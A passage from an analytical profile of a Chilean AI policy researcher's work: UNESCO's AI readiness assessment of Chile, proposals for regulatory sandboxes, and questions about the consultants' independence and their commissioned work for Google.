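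The method centres on a long questionnaire. The questions in UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) cover five dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | The national AI strategy and its budget, data protection, government purchasing |
| Social and cultural | Equality, public trust, environmental policy |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending, AI talent, public access to AI education |
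| Economic | Labour markets, investment |
| Technological and infrastructural | Gaps in internet access, distance to the nearest data centre, technical standards |

Many of the figures come from international databases. The legal questions take more judgement to answer, because they also cover whether anyone has evaluated a law or policy and what the results were. UNESCO does not rank countries by their answers, unlike the index in which Chile once came 47th.

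UNESCO seeks support from senior politicians while setting up a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's help. This usually includes a launch event, a workshop halfway through to fill gaps in the information, and a final workshop where a wider group comments on a draft. UNESCO then publishes a country report with a roadmap for changing laws, institutions and skills. The country can ask for a new assessment later to measure its progress.

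### Chile's assessment

Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's AI readiness assessment and did so in under a year, according to Índice Latam's *RAM Methodology*. UNESCO contracted Foresight, whose team organised the work, supported a committee of ministries and drafted the *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023).

In June and July 2023, the Ministry of Science held discussions in six regions, each on a different theme. For example, people in Antofagasta, in the mining north, discussed the future of work, and those in Magallanes, in the far south, discussed the environment. More than 200 people attended in person, and more than 100 experts took part in separate online sessions. The groups used "backcasting", in which they imagined good and bad versions of Chile in 2050, then worked backwards to what the country would have to do now to reach the good ones.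 The analysts combined manual reading with NLP. A topic-modelling paper that Guridi co-wrote recommended the same combination a year later.

The diagnosis found serious gaps in Chile's law. The data protection act dated from 1999, and Congress had approved only four of 60 proposed amendments. Penalties were too weak, and no single authority enforced the rules. No law covered government purchases of AI systems, and no one had to tell people when an AI system was in use. Infrastructure was better but uneven. UNESCO praised Chile's internet speeds in its notice of the report's launch, but high-speed fixed network coverage was 70% in urban areas and only 10% in rural ones.

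Foresight's team made 20 recommendations and marked ten as priorities. The first was to give the data protection and cybersecurity bills maximum urgency in Congress, which the 2021 action plan had recommended only for the data protection bill. The team also proposed a specialised body to monitor how the state carries out its AI policy and whether AI systems comply with the law. Other priorities included better statistics on AI use, AI strategies for local governments and ethical conditions in public purchasing.

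The government used the results in its 2024 update of the National AI Policy and in a bill that sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Some of the recommendations, such as the data protection law, depended on Congress, so Índice Latam overstates when it writes that the updated policy incorporated all of them.

A bigger problem is that UNESCO's method calls for an independent consultant, but Foresight's team included the coordinator of the policy under review and a former undersecretary of the government that adopted it. Their knowledge of the ministries must have helped, and they had no obvious reason to soften criticism of a 1999 data law. But their report examines the policy itself much less closely. One question in the questionnaire is whether a diverse team wrote the national strategy, and the report's answer is that, "although not explicitly stated", the working groups aimed for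 inclusive representation. The report also attributes the policy's survival partly to participation, which is Guridi's own thesis. These passages are best read as a self-assessment, although the team did recommend that the government start evaluating the policy early.

### The same questions in other countries

In his CV, Guridi lists later assessments of the Dominican Republic (2024), Cambodia and Cuba (both 2025). In January 2026 he was still working on El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes the presentation of the El Salvador assessment. In March 2026, Guridi reported finishing the consultations in Honduras and holding four in Panama with more than 100 participants. He has also taught public servants about AI for UNESCO, in Bogotá in December 2025 and in Asunción in March 2026.

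These countries differ enormously in wealth, politics and language, but the basic questionnaire is the same for all of them. Guridi addressed the problem of fitting it to each country in *Context Matters: Localising UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology*, a February 2026 report for UNESCO written with Adya Danaditya, Shazade Jameson and Cristina Martinez Pinto. UNESCO's guidance already allows some adaptation. For example, a team can use local figures where an international database omits the country, and how it carries out the assessment depends on the country's circumstances and the available budget.

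In Chile, Foresight Consulting found that officials gave little time or useful information when the consultants approached them one by one. Officials were eager to talk about their work with AI when they met in a group and nobody called the exercise an evaluation. Even those who were not using AI did this, the consultants add, so such answers need checking. The consultants also found that governments resist an assessment when they expect to do badly. Chile's ministry cooperated because it wanted material for its policy update, an incentive that other countries may not have.

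The firm had weaker evidence for another of its lessons, that ideas about AI vary by region. The consultants based it on people in the north talking about mining and people in the south talking about the environment, but the organisers had assigned the environment to a southern region as its theme. The mining talk probably does reflect local concerns, since the theme in Antofagasta, in the north, was work in general. To separate the effect of the region from that of the theme, the organisers would have had to hold discussions on the same theme in several regions.

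### The case for regulatory sandboxes

Guridi has addressed regulatory sandboxes more often than any other policy tool. In 2021, while he headed a unit at Chile's Ministry of Economy, the ministry held discussions on which sectors should have them first. It also published *Sandbox Regulatorio de Inteligencia Artificial en Chile* (2021), a paper meant to inform a national debate that the ministry called urgent.

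The readiness report that he and Trivelli helped draft argues that AI changes faster than the law, so rules tend to arrive late, but that too much regulation makes innovation more expensive. In a sandbox, a company can test a system with some certainty about how the regulator will treat it. The regulator can try out a possible rule on a few companies and study the effect before applying it to everyone.

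UNESCO recommended that Chile set up sandboxes in "critical areas" such as logistics, health, environmental care and the creative industries. The Ministry of Science would be responsible, with a target date of 2024. It would first study similar schemes, especially Colombia's, and work with international organisations, as Chile was already doing with CAF, a Latin American development bank. Drawing on the OECD, the report adds that sandboxes include ways to protect users.

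The report's three foreign examples show how widely sandboxes vary. Colombia's sandbox helps companies build AI tools that meet privacy standards. In South Korea, companies can get waivers from existing rules, which puts users at more risk than Colombia's approach, and the government uses data from the tests to write new rules. Brazil's data protection authority had only just invited proposals for a scheme on algorithmic transparency at the time of the report.

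The report gives no results for any of these schemes, and it does not explain how a health sandbox would protect patients or who would compensate them if a test went wrong. Guridi and Trivelli later addressed how to put sandboxes into practice in *Recomendaciones para la implementación de sandboxes regulatorios de IA*, which the Inter-American Development Bank published in September 2025. Derechos Digitales' *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa* (2025) describes sandboxes as an emerging trend in Latin America and Europe, helped in Europe by the EU's AI Act. In the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, an officer of the association says that Chile's AI legislation includes sandboxes, along with stricter duties for high-risk uses.

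### Testing laws and generative AI

A sandbox can also test a law. In *Publications*, Guridi lists a 2025 book chapter with Carla Illanes about piloting Chile's future data protection law. The chapter presents sandboxes as a way to prototype public policy. Participants in the 2023 discussion on regulation had asked for something similar, so that legislators would have evidence of a rule's effects. Data protection was a sensible area for a pilot because Chile enacted the new law in December 2024 but delayed its entry into force until December 2026. The law creates an agency to oversee public bodies and companies that had never answered to a single authority, and a pilot in the meantime could have revealed unclear duties before anyone faced a fine.

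Generative AI is harder to test in a regulatory sandbox. A regulator can test a tool that reads X-rays against one set of health rules, but a general chatbot has so many uses that the regulator learns little about the others by testing one. Guridi wrote *Redesigning AI Regulatory Sandboxes for Generative AI* with Bhargavi Ganesh and Thiago Moraes, and scholars discussed it at a privacy law conference in May 2026. Its subtitle, *Beyond Traditional For-Profit Innovation*, suggests that the three want sandboxes to serve more than companies with a product to sell.

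Guridi first recommended sandboxes before he did comparative research on them. His CV lists a 2025 workshop paper on 17 AI sandboxes, written with Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang, Hauke Sandhaus and Qian Yang. In January 2026, he and Ganesh were still preparing a systematic review of the literature. The 2023 recommendation to Chile relied more on reasoning about why sandboxes should work than on evidence that they did, though governments often have to act before such evidence exists.

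### Chile as a "sandbox nation"

Correa, Luco and Humeres used interviews, focus groups and observation of debates in Congress to study how users, developers and decision-makers in Chile understand AI. In all three groups, they found a widespread perception of the country as a "test subject" or "sandbox nation" for AI. They connect this perception with the unequal power between the countries that develop the technology and those that receive it.

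This complaint is about technology that arrives without a supervisor, a time limit or rules. A regulatory sandbox has all three, so the complaint does not directly apply to Guridi's proposal. A well-run sandbox could even give Chile more control over foreign products. But if companies get exemptions while the public has no say in the terms, the scheme would confirm what people already suspect. That risk is more serious because health is one of the possible sectors.

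Guridi told Índice Latam that the readiness consultations had found "an overall optimistic view of AI" in Chile, but Correa and colleagues found that users often saw AI as an opaque force imposed on them and trusted it because it worked, without understanding it. Each finding can be true of the people consulted for it. The readiness sessions drew on universities, industry, government and civil society, and Foresight acknowledges that people who choose to attend such events may not represent society as a whole.

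Users in the study asked for more transparency and human oversight when discussing a particular system than when discussing AI in general. Foresight had likewise found that broad discussions of AI produce platitudes. A ministry planning a sandbox would therefore learn more by asking future users about the specific system than by holding another consultation on AI in general.

### Foresight's study for Google

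Foresight also works for Google, which sells AI. In 2025 Foresight produced *AI Sprinters Report: Una Oportunidad Histórica para Chile* ("A Historic Opportunity for Chile") for the company, on AI's potential effect on the Chilean economy. Guridi's CV lists a companion report on Mexico.

That November, Guridi presented the results to more than 100 leaders at ICARE, a Chilean business organisation. Representatives of Google, the Inter-American Development Bank and the two presidential candidates then discussed the results on a panel. He presented the study again at one of the bank's forums in Washington in April 2026.

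Google gains if Chilean companies and ministries adopt AI quickly. It was the client for a report that calls AI a historic opportunity, and it was represented on the panel where advisers to Chile's next president heard the results. The economic estimates could still be right, but they deserve less weight than estimates from a source with no commercial interest in AI adoption.

The connection is more awkward because participants in Foresight's 2023 readiness sessions worried that a few global companies controlled AI, and Foresight's team recorded this among its main conclusions. Two years later, the firm was working for Google, one of the largest of those companies. Guridi openly names Google as the client on his website and in his CV.

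### Flexible rules and useful friction

Guridi describes his interest as "pragmatic and flexible technology governance", by which he means that countries have to make policy for technologies they are still learning about, and should be able to adapt it as they learn. He also studies why a model of regulation that works in one country may fail in another. In August 2025, he gave a keynote on fitting AI governance to local context at a meeting on AI for law enforcement in Curitiba, Brazil, and in the talk's subtitle he rejected "one-size-fits-all" rules.

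His broadest work on the subject is *Paradoxical Strategies for Emerging Technology Governance*, a working paper written with Pertuzé, Cheyre and Clara Caffrey and posted in February 2026. In *A paradoxical approach to building policy mixes for emerging technologies*, an earlier description of the project, Guridi, Pertuzé and Cheyre call policy for new technologies paradoxical and examine how officials assemble a "policy mix", a combination of measures meant to work together.

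Chile's readiness report describes several conflicts that such a mix would have to handle. People want algorithms to be transparent, but they also want their data kept private. AI policy needs long-term commitments, but a Chilean president serves for four years. Regulation can protect people, but too much of it raises the cost of innovation. A sandbox is one way to manage this last conflict, since it relaxes or adjusts the rules for a few companies without deciding what the rules should be for all of them.

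The three researchers interviewed 28 people in 22 countries, on every continent. That range is unusually wide for a study of this kind, but it left at least 16 of the countries with only one interviewee. The interviews can show that officials in very different places describe similar dilemmas. They are weaker evidence of how any one government dealt with those dilemmas, because in most countries no second interviewee could confirm or dispute the account.

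Guridi also sees value in friction, by which he means the resistance and negotiation that follow when AI is introduced into existing institutions. On his earlier website, he calls it "a generative force to enhance deliberation". He takes the idea further in the title of his 2026 book review in the journal *Tapuya*, *Friction as method*. His park study illustrates the value of friction well, because the faulty images prompted discussion among residents.

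Friction can also only waste time, as it did for the public servant who wanted a bulk email service. Anyone designing a consultation or a sandbox would need to know which delays make people think and which only wear them out, and Guridi's brief statements do not include a way to tell.

Guridi does not mention severe or long-term risks from AI in his accounts of his research or his lists of publications and talks.
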